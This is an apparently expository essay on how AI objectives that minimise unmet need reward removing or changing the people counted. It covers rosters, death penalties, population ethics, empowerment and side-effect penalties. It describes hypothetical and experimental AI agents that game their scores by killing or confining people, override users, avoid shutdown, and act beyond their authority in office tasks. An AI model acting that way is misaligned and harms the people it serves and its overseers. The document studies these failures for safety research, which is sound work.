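The simplest repair is to count a patient as a failure if she dies or is readmitted. Glance and colleagues tested this on 344,565 admissions to 204 New York State hospitals for the programme's three original conditions, aiming to remove what they call the "death bonus" from the readmission measure. They counted deaths in hospital and readmissions within seven days, a period they chose because it made the two about equally common.

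| Rating by readmissions alone | Rated good when deaths also count | Rated average | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 23 | 130 | 11 |
| Poor | 0 | 5 | 19 |

About a fifth of the average hospitals moved into another group, though none moved from good to poor or from poor to good. This doesn't contradict the finding of little bias, which was about whether the survivors' readmission rate is a fair estimate for everyone. Using that rate for everyone is like giving the missing Estonians their past incomes. Counting each death as a failure is like giving them the income equivalent to death, and it again makes a bigger difference.

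The combined measure still has gaps. Glance and colleagues had data only on deaths in hospital, so a hospital could improve its score by sending a dying patient home, as long as she did not return within the week. A measure that counts each patient once also gives a hospital no reason to save someone it has already readmitted. And if a death counts the same as a readmission, saving a patient who later has to come back does not improve the score. In the heart-failure study, the 30-day death and readmission rates add up to 27.2 percent before the programme and 27.0 percent after the fines began. With equal weights, the combined measure would show a slight improvement, despite 14 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

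Haneuse and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by reporting readmissions and deaths side by side and sorting hospitals into four groups. This suits a regulator, who can look at both figures and ask questions. But software that has to choose between two actions still needs a weight to trade one figure off against the other.

Marang-van de Mheen, of Leiden University Medical Center, warns that counting deaths wrongly can bias a comparison of hospitals just as ignoring them can. A hospital whose patients often die of something it never treated would look bad for reasons outside its control.

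### A fixed roster for an AI system

An AI objective can use the same repair. Before the system starts, someone outside it lists the people whose needs it must serve, and the system cannot alter the list. On each later day, each listed person who is present adds their unmet need to the total as before, and each who is missing adds a fixed penalty, so an absence counts against the system instead of counting as zero.

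Medicare's rules on hospice care, which aims to make dying patients comfortable, show why the date of the list matters. When officials designed Medicare's published death rates for hospitals, some worried that if they left out all hospice patients, a hospital could improve its figures by enrolling its sickest patients in a hospice. According to *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization for pneumonia*, they decided to leave out only patients who had enrolled before admission or on the first day. A hospital could not remove patients from the count by enrolling them later.

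### How large should the charge be?

The charge for a missing resident has to be at least the amount of help she would lack if she were present and got none. In the short-staffed care home, each of the ten residents needed six hours of help a day and got five, so the total shortfall was ten hours. Removing one resident cut it to four, because it also freed the five hours of help she was getting. If the charge were one hour, her shortfall before she was removed, the total would be five, and the robot would still gain by removing her. Removal stops lowering the total only when the charge reaches six hours.

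Designers who don't know each person's needs could give anyone who has died or left the worst possible score. Nobody would then score better missing than present. This is the same idea as Baland and colleagues' requirement that γ be at least 1, and it works for a total or an average. It works badly for an objective that minimises the largest unmet need. After one resident dies, even of old age, the largest score stays at the worst possible value, and the robot can no longer improve the objective by helping the others.

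A large penalty for missing residents also gives the robot a strong reason to prolong life. Suppose a missing resident adds 24 units a day to the total and a dying resident in severe pain adds 10. Each extra day she lives then keeps the total 14 units lower than if she had died, so the robot would favour another operation over a hospice bed and would have a reason to talk her out of refusing treatment. Baland and colleagues can assume that almost everyone prefers life in poverty to death because they are discussing people under 50. The assumption is weaker for someone in the last week of a painful illness.

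### How long should it last?

Kanbur and Mukherjee's cutoff of 80 years would be a poor choice for a care home, where many residents are older than that. The measure would not count their deaths, so it could still be improved by letting them die. The death of a 79-year-old would count for only a year. *Too Young to Die* uses a deliberately cautious cutoff of 50 to compare countries, which would protect no one in the home.

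A safer measure sets an end date that doesn't depend on age, such as the end of the robot's contract, and until then applies a penalty for each person who has died or left. The penalty lasts as long as that person's needs would have counted.

Baland and colleagues also compare two ways of deciding when to count the years of life lost to a death. One of their measures counts each lost year when it would have been lived, so today's figure for Rwanda still includes children killed in the 1994 genocide. The other, which produced the figures for 2015, counts all the lost years in the year of the death. It responds faster to current policy and needs less data.

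For a robot, the second method amounts to a one-off penalty that grows with the time remaining. If 1,000 days remain and the daily charge is 24 units, the penalty for a death is 24,000 units, applied at once. That is enough at any discount factor, because discounting can only shrink the later savings. A robot with no end date would have to use the daily charge instead.

### People who join later

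If the designers freeze the list of residents on 1 January, a resident who moves in on 1 February is not on it. Her needs do not affect the score, so the robot scores best by giving all the help to the residents on the list.

If the measure adds people as they arrive, the robot may gain by influencing who arrives. A newcomer can only add unmet need to the score, so the score is best when the newcomer has no needs or the bed stays empty. Hospitals can do something like this when they treat people without admitting them. Medicare's programme left out patients whose first visit was to an observation unit, so what happened to them afterwards did not count. Wadhera and colleagues also mention that hospitals have increasingly recorded severe pneumonia as sepsis or respiratory failure, which takes some of the sickest patients out of the pneumonia figures.

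It helps to count people from the moment they ask for help, before the robot makes any decision about them. A care home would count everyone who applied, and a hospital would count everyone a doctor had referred, including those who later disappeared from an NHS waiting list. The robot could then gain nothing by turning applicants away, though it could still gain by discouraging people from applying. This method doesn't work for people who haven't been born, because they can't ask for help. A list of existing people ignores their needs, and a list that adds them at birth gives the system a reason to prefer fewer births, unless the objective also gives credit for each living person.

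### Deaths that nobody caused

Exempting natural deaths from the count would be dangerous, even though some residents will die however good the care is and it seems unfair to penalise the robot for those deaths. Someone would have to decide which deaths were natural, probably from medication records and sensor logs that the robot helps to keep, so the robot could improve its score by killing a resident in a way that looked like heart failure.

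A death the robot cannot prevent or delay adds the same penalty to every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan scores best and needs no exemption when the robot is choosing. The unfairness of counting such deaths matters when people use the score to compare homes, because a home that accepts very frail residents will have more deaths and may stop accepting them. Hospital researchers deal with this by comparing deaths with the number expected for patients of the same age and health. A care home could do the same, as long as someone else works out the expected number before the robot starts, using records the robot did not write.

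### People who want to leave

A single penalty for everyone who has died or left cannot work, because some people leave for good reasons. For example, a resident who would have one unit of unmet need a day if she stayed might prefer to live with her daughter.

- With no charge, the robot gains one unit a day when she goes, so it has a reason to push her out.
- With a charge of 24, it loses 23 units a day when she goes, so it has a reason to hide the telephone.
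- With a charge of one, it gains and loses nothing, and she can decide for herself.

The penalty for leaving should therefore be neutral, like the incomes in Lefèbvre and colleagues' theorem, so that a departure neither improves nor worsens the score. In a short-staffed home, a resident's departure also frees help for others, so the neutral penalty has to offset that benefit too. The penalty for dying should be much larger than neutral.

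Kanbur and Mukherjee briefly suggest assigning migrants an income exactly at the poverty line for the years they spend elsewhere. They call this neutral, but someone at the poverty line has no shortfall, so the rule gives a departed person the best possible score. If one of the four poor people in the group of ten emigrated, the current poverty rate would fall to 30 percent, because she would still be counted, but as not poor. Dropping her from the statistics would lower it only to 33 percent. The repair would therefore let a government reduce the rate further by expelling poor people than it could have before.

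A home could instead check on people after they leave. If someone independent phoned the resident at her daughter's house each month and recorded what she lacked, the robot would have no reason to push her somewhere worse. It would still gain by sending her somewhere better against her will, so the caller would also have to ask whether she had wanted to leave.

If a death carries a larger penalty than a departure, the robot gains when a death is counted as a departure, so it could discharge a resident a few days before she was likely to die. To prevent this, the home has to keep her on the list after she leaves and apply the penalty for death if she dies soon afterwards. Medicare's readmission measure followed patients for 30 days after discharge. The same period would catch a robot that discharged residents who died within the month, but not one that discharged them earlier.

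## Does it help to give value to people's presence and to their options?

Valuing people's presence and their options helps, but both approaches create new problems. A measure can add a fixed amount to the score for each person present, so that losing someone lowers it. But an amount large enough to protect everyone also rewards adding people who are badly off. A measure can instead reward what people are able to do, since people lose options when they die or are confined. Researchers have trained assistants this way with some success, but if the reward is too strong, an assistant may hinder people. It may also give one person more options by taking them from someone else.

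### A credit for each person

Take the home with five residents, whose shortfalls are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7. If the objective credits *c* points for each resident and subtracts her shortfall, the score is

*S* = Σ (*c* − *d*ᵢ).

| Change | *c* = 0 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 15 | 30 |
| Meet all the needs of the worst-off resident | −3 | 22 | 37 |
| Remove the worst-off resident | −3 | 17 | 29 |
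| Add a resident with a shortfall of 7 | −17 | 13 | 31 |

With a credit of 5, removing the worst-off resident still raises the score from 15 to 17, so the robot does better by removing her unless care can relieve at least two units of her need. With a credit of 8, removing her lowers the score from 30 to 29, so the robot no longer gains by it. But adding a newcomer who is just as badly off now raises the score from 30 to 31.

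No value of *c* avoids both problems. A resident with shortfall *d* adds *c* − *d* to the score. If *c* − *d* is positive, the score falls when she leaves and rises when someone like her arrives, and if it is negative, the reverse happens.

At a credit of 8, admitting seven people who each have a shortfall of 7 raises the score as much as meeting all the needs of the worst-off resident. The robot will therefore fill beds if that is easier than relieving pain. In a care home this may do some good, because the newcomers were already in need and may be better off inside. The same incentive is worse in a system that can influence how many people are born, because the system would be creating the need as well as the person.

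The credit also works only when the objective is a total. The average of *c* − *d*ᵢ is *c* minus the average shortfall, so the credit adds the same constant whoever lives in the home and doesn't change the robot's incentives.

### Keeping people who want to leave

A credit for presence, like a large charge for each missing resident, gives the robot a reason to keep people who want to leave. With a daily credit of 8, the robot would gain by keeping a resident against her will even if her unhappiness raised her daily shortfall from 1 to 7, because her presence would still add a net point each day. Imitating agents prolonged their episodes for the same reason when their rewards were always positive. A company that rewards software for every month a subscriber stays gives it a similar reason to make cancelling difficult.

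### Critical levels and the repugnant conclusion

Economists and philosophers have studied such credits in theories about which populations are better. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) defines a critical level as the lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's wellbeing and adds up the results.

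To compare this with the care home, suppose a life with no unmet need has a wellbeing of 10, each unit of shortfall subtracts 1, and a life at zero is neutral for the person living it. A credit of 10 then sets the critical level at zero, which gives ordinary total utilitarianism. A credit of 8 sets it at 2. A plain deficit objective has no credit, so its critical level is 10 and any life with unmet need lowers the score.

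A critical level of zero leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. For example, ten people with a wellbeing of 9 score 90, while 91 people with a wellbeing of 1 score 91. Bossert and colleagues list several philosophers and economists who think this conclusion may be acceptable, but many others want a theory that avoids it.

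A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to the "sadistic conclusion". With a critical level of 2, adding four people with welfare 1 lowers the score by 4, while adding one person with welfare −1 lowers it by only 3. Creating one person whose life is worse than nothing therefore scores better than creating four people whose lives are worth living. Subramanian argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* that this is a less serious threat to critical-level theories than it appears.

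Making the credit for each extra person shrink as the population grows doesn't solve the problem. Bossert and colleagues study a broad class of such rules and prove that any rule in that class that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. The proof needs one mild assumption, roughly that inequalities within a fixed group matter less and less as the total population becomes very large.

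Unlike the robot's score, these theories count whole lives, so a woman who dies stays in the sum. Suppose her life so far has a wellbeing of 500 and another good year would add 10. Killing her now would make the total 10 lower, because the theory subtracts the critical level once whether or not she lives the extra year. The robot's credit applies each day, so the robot can avoid a day's negative score by removing her. With a credit of 8, it would gain by removing someone with a shortfall of 9, even though her days are still worth living by the scale above.

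This suggests a better design, which gives the full 10 points for each day a person is present and subtracts a fixed penalty once, when the robot adds someone. Removing a resident never recovers the penalty, so it raises the robot's score only if her remaining days would be worse than neutral. A large enough penalty also stops the robot from adding people whose lives would be only slightly good. However, the design still leads to the sadistic conclusion and still gives the robot an incentive to keep people who want to leave.

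### Five conditions that no theory can meet

Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and hope that the difficulties end there. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that they do not. He sets five conditions that seem hard to reject, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
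- General Non-Extreme Priority: giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
- Non-Elitism: lowering one person's welfare slightly can be worthwhile if it raises enough worse-off people to her new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
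- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition. Ten people at welfare level 9 have a total of 90, while ten people at −50 and 591 people at 1 have a total of 91, so the second population ranks higher even though it includes ten people in agony. Setting a positive critical level violates Weak Non-Sadism, because adding enough people with lives barely worth living lowers the score more than adding any fixed number of miserable people.

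Arrhenius does not assume that every two populations can be compared. A theory that leaves the hard cases unranked still fails, because each condition requires a ranking.

### What the theorems mean for an AI objective

Eckersley applied theorems of this kind to AI to argue, in the words of his subtitle, that an AI "should not have a utility function". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) explains his argument that the conditions together require a cycle in which each state of the world is better than the next and the last is better than the first. An objective function gives every state a number, and numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle, so any objective function violates at least one condition.

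He also proves that the uncertain objectives he recommends instead have a minimum probability of error. If four required comparisons form a cycle, every complete ranking gets at least one of them wrong. A system that divides its confidence among several rankings must therefore have at least a one-in-four probability of getting some particular comparison wrong. For a cycle of *n* comparisons, the minimum is 1/*n*.

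Other writers on AI have mostly looked for ways to proceed despite such results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that ethical theories vote on each action, each with influence proportional to how likely the designers think it is to be right. This runs into another impossibility theorem, by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under Arrow's conditions, which include never choosing an action when every theory prefers another, any voting system that doesn't use chance lets one theory determine every choice.

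*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a democratic approach in which people choose principles for AI through voting and discussion, instead of having a machine continually add up their views. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to having a single system optimise humanity's combined preferences, partly because this would concentrate immense power. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) finds social welfare functions useful but warns that they assume a complete set of social preferences, which may not exist.

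The theorems may also matter less in practice than they appear to. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* points out that disagreement between theories makes no difference to a decision if they all recommend the same policy. The care home case is similar. Total, average and critical-level theories that count whole lives differ on how many people there should be, but they all imply that cutting short a life with good years ahead makes things worse, as long as nobody else is affected.

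That disagreement becomes serious if a system can influence population size. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares three standard welfare functions and concludes that a very powerful AI would produce vastly different outcomes depending on which one it maximised. A general version of these functions has one parameter for aversion to inequality and another, between 0 and 1, for how much population size counts. The value chosen for the second parameter could determine how many people a powerful system brings into existence.

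### Measuring what a person can do

The other repair leaves aside how well a person is doing and rewards her empowerment, meaning how much her own actions affect what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. If *A* is a sequence of her actions over the next *T* steps and *S*ₜ is the state of the world at the end, her empowerment in the current state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*ₜ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*ₜ | *s*) = *H*(*S*ₜ | *s*) − *H*(*S*ₜ | *A*, *s*).

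*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know what she does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is how much we learn about the outcome from knowing her actions. We take the maximum over all the ways she might choose her actions, so the formula measures what she could do rather than what she usually does.

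If each of a person's actions always has the same result, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. Someone who can reach eight different situations has three bits of empowerment. A call button that always brings a nurse gives a resident one bit, since she can choose between a visit and no visit. If the button works only half the time, she has about 0.32 bits, and if the robot disconnects it, she has none. Disconnecting the button therefore improves a score that rewards fewer calls, even though it reduces her empowerment.

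A dead resident has no actions, and a resident locked in a room ends up in the same room whatever she tries, so both score zero bits or close to it. Zero is the worst possible score on this measure, although it is the best possible score on a deficit objective.

### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an assistant could help in this way without knowing what a person wanted. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square was the goal. One version tried to work out the goal from the person's movements, and another tried to increase the number of states the person could reach. Each condition had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

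| Assistant's method | Success when trapped in a corner | Success when trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further information, so nothing changed. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block. But the person took longer with that assistant, needing 4.8 steps on average from the centre, compared with 2.57 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short, correct list.

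Du and colleagues also had people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but could not see the site. It earned a reward for successful landings and, in one version, a small bonus for the player's empowerment. The 20 participants played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds without the bonus and 33 percent with it, because the bonus taught the copilot to keep the craft slow and stable. Participants also rated their control higher with the bonus, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

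When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. Du and colleagues attribute this to an excessive priority on stability. The measure probably contributed too, since a craft can reach many more places from the air than after it has landed. Like the credit for presence, a strong reward for options can keep people where they are. A care robot with such a reward might discourage a resident from any decision that closes off others, such as selling her house or moving to a hospice.

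### Training a coding assistant to leave the decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These models often write a long passage that begins well and then assumes something the programmer did not intend. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that finishes the obvious part and stops at the programmer's next real decision.

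Their method cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the method keeps the longest one whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to write only that much. The reasoning is that predictable text gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so she loses little if the assistant writes it for her.

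In a simulation with 554 programming problems, another language model played the programmer. Training the assistant by this method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent compared with training it on ordinary continuations. With the smallest assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was more than double the rate with the strongest alternative.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, comparing their assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions.

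| | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time, but weaker evidence about empowerment, because the method measures how predictable the next passage is, not what the programmer can do afterwards. The tasks were also competition problems, which differ from most real programming, and the programs used for training were written by a language model rather than by people.

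People's preferences can also conflict with their empowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values, for example when Claude wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users rated conversations more highly when this risk was greater. An assistant trained on approval could therefore become more popular as it made people less able to judge for themselves.

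### Options are not welfare

Empowerment doesn't measure how people feel. A resident in severe pain who can steer her wheelchair anywhere scores higher than a comfortable one who is recovering in bed. Giving the resident in pain a painkiller that makes her drowsy lowers her score. The measure also counts outcomes that nobody wants, so a choice between eight kinds of injury scores the same as a choice between eight holidays.

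Several recent studies, including the one by Ellis and colleagues, use a version called effective empowerment, which is easier to estimate. It measures the influence of what the person actually does instead of the most influence she could have. But a contented resident who spends every afternoon in the garden is perfectly predictable, so that choice adds nothing to her effective empowerment, even if she is free to go elsewhere.

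Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that the original measure has no clear connection to reaching goals. They consider a wide range of possible goals and estimate how likely the person is to reach each one, with a discount for delay. If *C* is that discounted probability for a particular goal, the person's power is

log₂ Σ *C*², added up over all her possible goals.

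Someone who can choose between eight goals and be sure of reaching whichever she picks has three bits of power. Squaring *C* gives more weight to reliability, so two goals she is certain to reach count for more than four she has an even chance of reaching. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and the system does not need to know what any of them currently wants. But it treats all possible goals alike, whether or not anyone would ever pursue them.

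An earlier version of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) offered a "cautious assessment" that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. It supported this with a mathematical analysis of simplified situations.

### Empowerment is hard to measure

Exact calculation is possible only in very small worlds. Lunar Lander has six possible actions at each step, so a player has more than 3,000 trillion possible sequences over 20 steps. Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random sequences and measured how widely the final positions varied. This is quick, but it doesn't distinguish control from chance. A resident sliding on a wet floor might end up in many places without choosing any of them. In the grid experiment, this method also made people slower to arrive, and in one corner trial the person never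 arrived.

A short time horizon makes the calculation easier but can leave out slow harm. If a robot's measure covers only the next hour, it will not show that a resident is gradually losing the strength to walk.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores language models on whether their behaviour supports people's agency. In one test, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question but asks not to be told the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps her work it out. Such tests are practical for conversations, but they measure the assistant's conduct rather than what the person can do as a result.

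### Whose options count?

An assistant that empowers one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to help with the user's apparent goal, and gave it no reward for anything that happened to the bystander. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

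| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment was the safer objective when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. But even the empowering assistant left the bystander worse off in more than a quarter of layouts. In one, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

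An objective that rewarded both the user's and the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals under this objective. Yang and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get, and that with many bystanders the assistant may not know what each of them can do.

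Combining many people's empowerment into one score again raises the question of whom to count. Adding people can increase a total even if each has few options, since 301 people with a tenth of a bit each score more than ten people with three bits each. If the score is an average, removing the people with the fewest options improves it, just as removing those with the greatest need improves an average shortfall.

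Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores, giving the most weight to those with the least power. In the simplest version, a person with a score of b bits adds 2^(−b) to a sum, and a lower sum is better. Four residents with three bits each give a sum of 0.5. If the robot confines one of them and her score falls to zero bits, the sum rises to 1.375, which is a strong reason not to confine her. But if the program deletes her record, the sum falls to 0.375, which is better than when all four were free.

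The sum is itself a deficit objective. It adds up people's lack of power, which can never fall below zero, so a person left out of the sum scores as well as an all-powerful one. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by assuming a fixed set of people, in which someone who dies still counts as a person with no power. Their objective therefore protects people only if the system cannot change who belongs to that set.

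## Can an agent be kept from influencing who is counted and what they want?

Designers can take away much of an agent's incentive to remove people or change what they want, but each of the main methods fails to block some harmful ways of meeting the objective or creates a new problem. These methods keep the objective of minimising unmet need. Designers can make the agent ignore gains that come from changing who is counted, penalise it for large changes, keep it uncertain about its goal, or have it judge its results by what people originally wanted. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds.

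### Ignoring gains from removal

A causal influence diagram shows how an agent's action can affect its score. For the care robot, the diagram needs five parts: the robot's action, the roster, the residents' wants, their deficits and the score. Arrows run from causes to effects, and three main paths lead from the action to the score:

- action → deficits → score, when the robot helps a resident
- action → wants → deficits → score, when it changes what she wants
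- action → roster → score, when it removes her

*Agent Incentives* (2021) says an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over some part of the world if influencing that part is a way to change its score. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have this incentive over the roster exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action through the roster to its score. The arrows must represent causes, because two diagrams can fit the same data equally well and only one of them may be right about the agent's incentives.

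Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by changing how the agent evaluates its actions. The agent counts only effects that travel along approved paths. For the protected part of the world, it assumes whatever would have happened under a default action. If *a* is the robot's action, *ā* the default and *Z* the roster, the robot maximises

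*U*(*a*, *Z* under *ā*),

which is the score that *a* would produce if the roster developed as it would under the default.

Suppose good care leaves each of ten residents with one unit of unmet need, neglect leaves each with three, and all ten would survive the day under the default. Good care scores −10 on either calculation. Emptying the home scores 0 on the ordinary calculation but −30 on the path-specific one, which assumes that all ten residents are still there and have been neglected.

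Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. An agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long way round earned 1 point and the short way earned 10, but a person blocked the short way. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and collected the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long way, because it calculated its options as if the person would still be on the path whatever it did. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, because the path was now clear.

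They also tested the path-specific objective on the simulated news site where context swapping had worked poorly. It slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted somewhat, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The researchers chose not to restrict the system's influence on how often each reader visited, because they thought it fine for a site to earn loyalty through good service. The mix of active readers therefore changed about as fast as before. A care robot would have to be kept from influencing either who is on the roster or what the residents want.

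This method makes the robot indifferent to whether people survive. Suppose a resident has a heart attack and will die unless the robot calls an ambulance. If the default is to do nothing, then in the calculation she dies whether or not the robot calls. If the designers instead freeze the roster at today's list, then in the calculation she lives either way. In both cases the robot gains nothing by saving her life.

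The robot would also ignore risks to her life. A sedative that relieves two units of distress but kills one patient in a hundred scores the same as a safe one that relieves as much. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and say that the protected part of the world must be "stable", meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but the survival of frail people is not.

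Designers would also struggle to calculate the score. They generally can't measure path-specific effects over several steps through experiments, so they need a simulator or extra assumptions about how the home works.

### Penalising large changes

Designers could instead penalise a robot for any change to the world that its task doesn't justify. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes such a penalty as a choice of a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world has moved from it.

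A simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once it has done anything irreversible, the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state of the world and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

(1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from now).

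This does distinguish one death from ten, but not by much. In a simplified home where the only facts are which of the ten residents are alive, the first death makes half of all states unreachable, the second makes half of the remainder unreachable, and so on. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for the first death, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight than others, perhaps using people's feedback, and designers would certainly need to do this for a care home.

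Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and adds up

|value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

for each of them. The extra goals can be random. The reasoning is that breaking something affects many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have written down.

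In one gridworld, a person paced back and forth across the agent's route and disappeared on contact. An agent without the penalty went straight through the person. The penalised agent reached its goal without touching the person, although its designers had not specified that people mattered. In another test, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent damage. When the penalty's weight was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and with it the chance to achieve any other goal.

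This is encouraging, but the person in that test was only an obstacle. Under a deficit objective, the robot gains directly from removing the resident, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The penalty also measures the robot's options, whereas empowerment measures the resident's. If most of the robot's extra goals have nothing to do with her, the penalty for removing her may be small.

The choice of baseline determines what happens to people who will die without help.

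| Compare the world with | Known fault | If a resident will die without help |
|---|---|---|
| How it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it | The robot pays if she dies, but also if she moves out for good |
| How it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back to break | The robot pays nothing if she dies, and may gain by undoing a rescue |
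| How it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent may leave delayed harm in place | The robot pays nothing if she dies |

Turner and colleagues got their best results by combining the last of these baselines with a forecast of each action's later effects. That version passed all five of their tests, including one in which the agent had to let itself be switched off. Their measure counts increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases, partly to stop the agent from gaining by avoiding shutdown. But saving a resident can also increase the robot's abilities, so the penalty may discourage rescues.

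Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that bad outcomes that would happen by default are not side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. They also show that if each action is compared only with doing nothing at that step, the agent can have no reason to prevent harm that it did cause. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Likewise, a care robot might give a resident a drug that needs an antidote an hour later, be penalised at once, and then have no reason to give the antidote.

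Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it would lead to disaster. In an example from the 2018 paper, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, residents of a home who rely on the robot for food and medicine would soon die if it did nothing, so compared with that baseline, killing them changes only how soon they die. Ordinary care by human staff would be a better baseline, but the designers would have to specify what ordinary care is.

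Researchers have begun to adapt these penalties to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used a set of text-based games to test a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. The penalty substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward.

Current agents do have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as contacting the wrong person. This happened even in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was by far the highest, at 38.8 percent, on tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the agent would have done better to ask.

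### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot has to learn about it from what she says and does. Russell proposes this as a replacement for the standard model of AI. In his version of the King Midas story, which Conn (2016) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, the robot asks Midas whether he really wants his food and relatives to turn to gold, rather than simply obeying.

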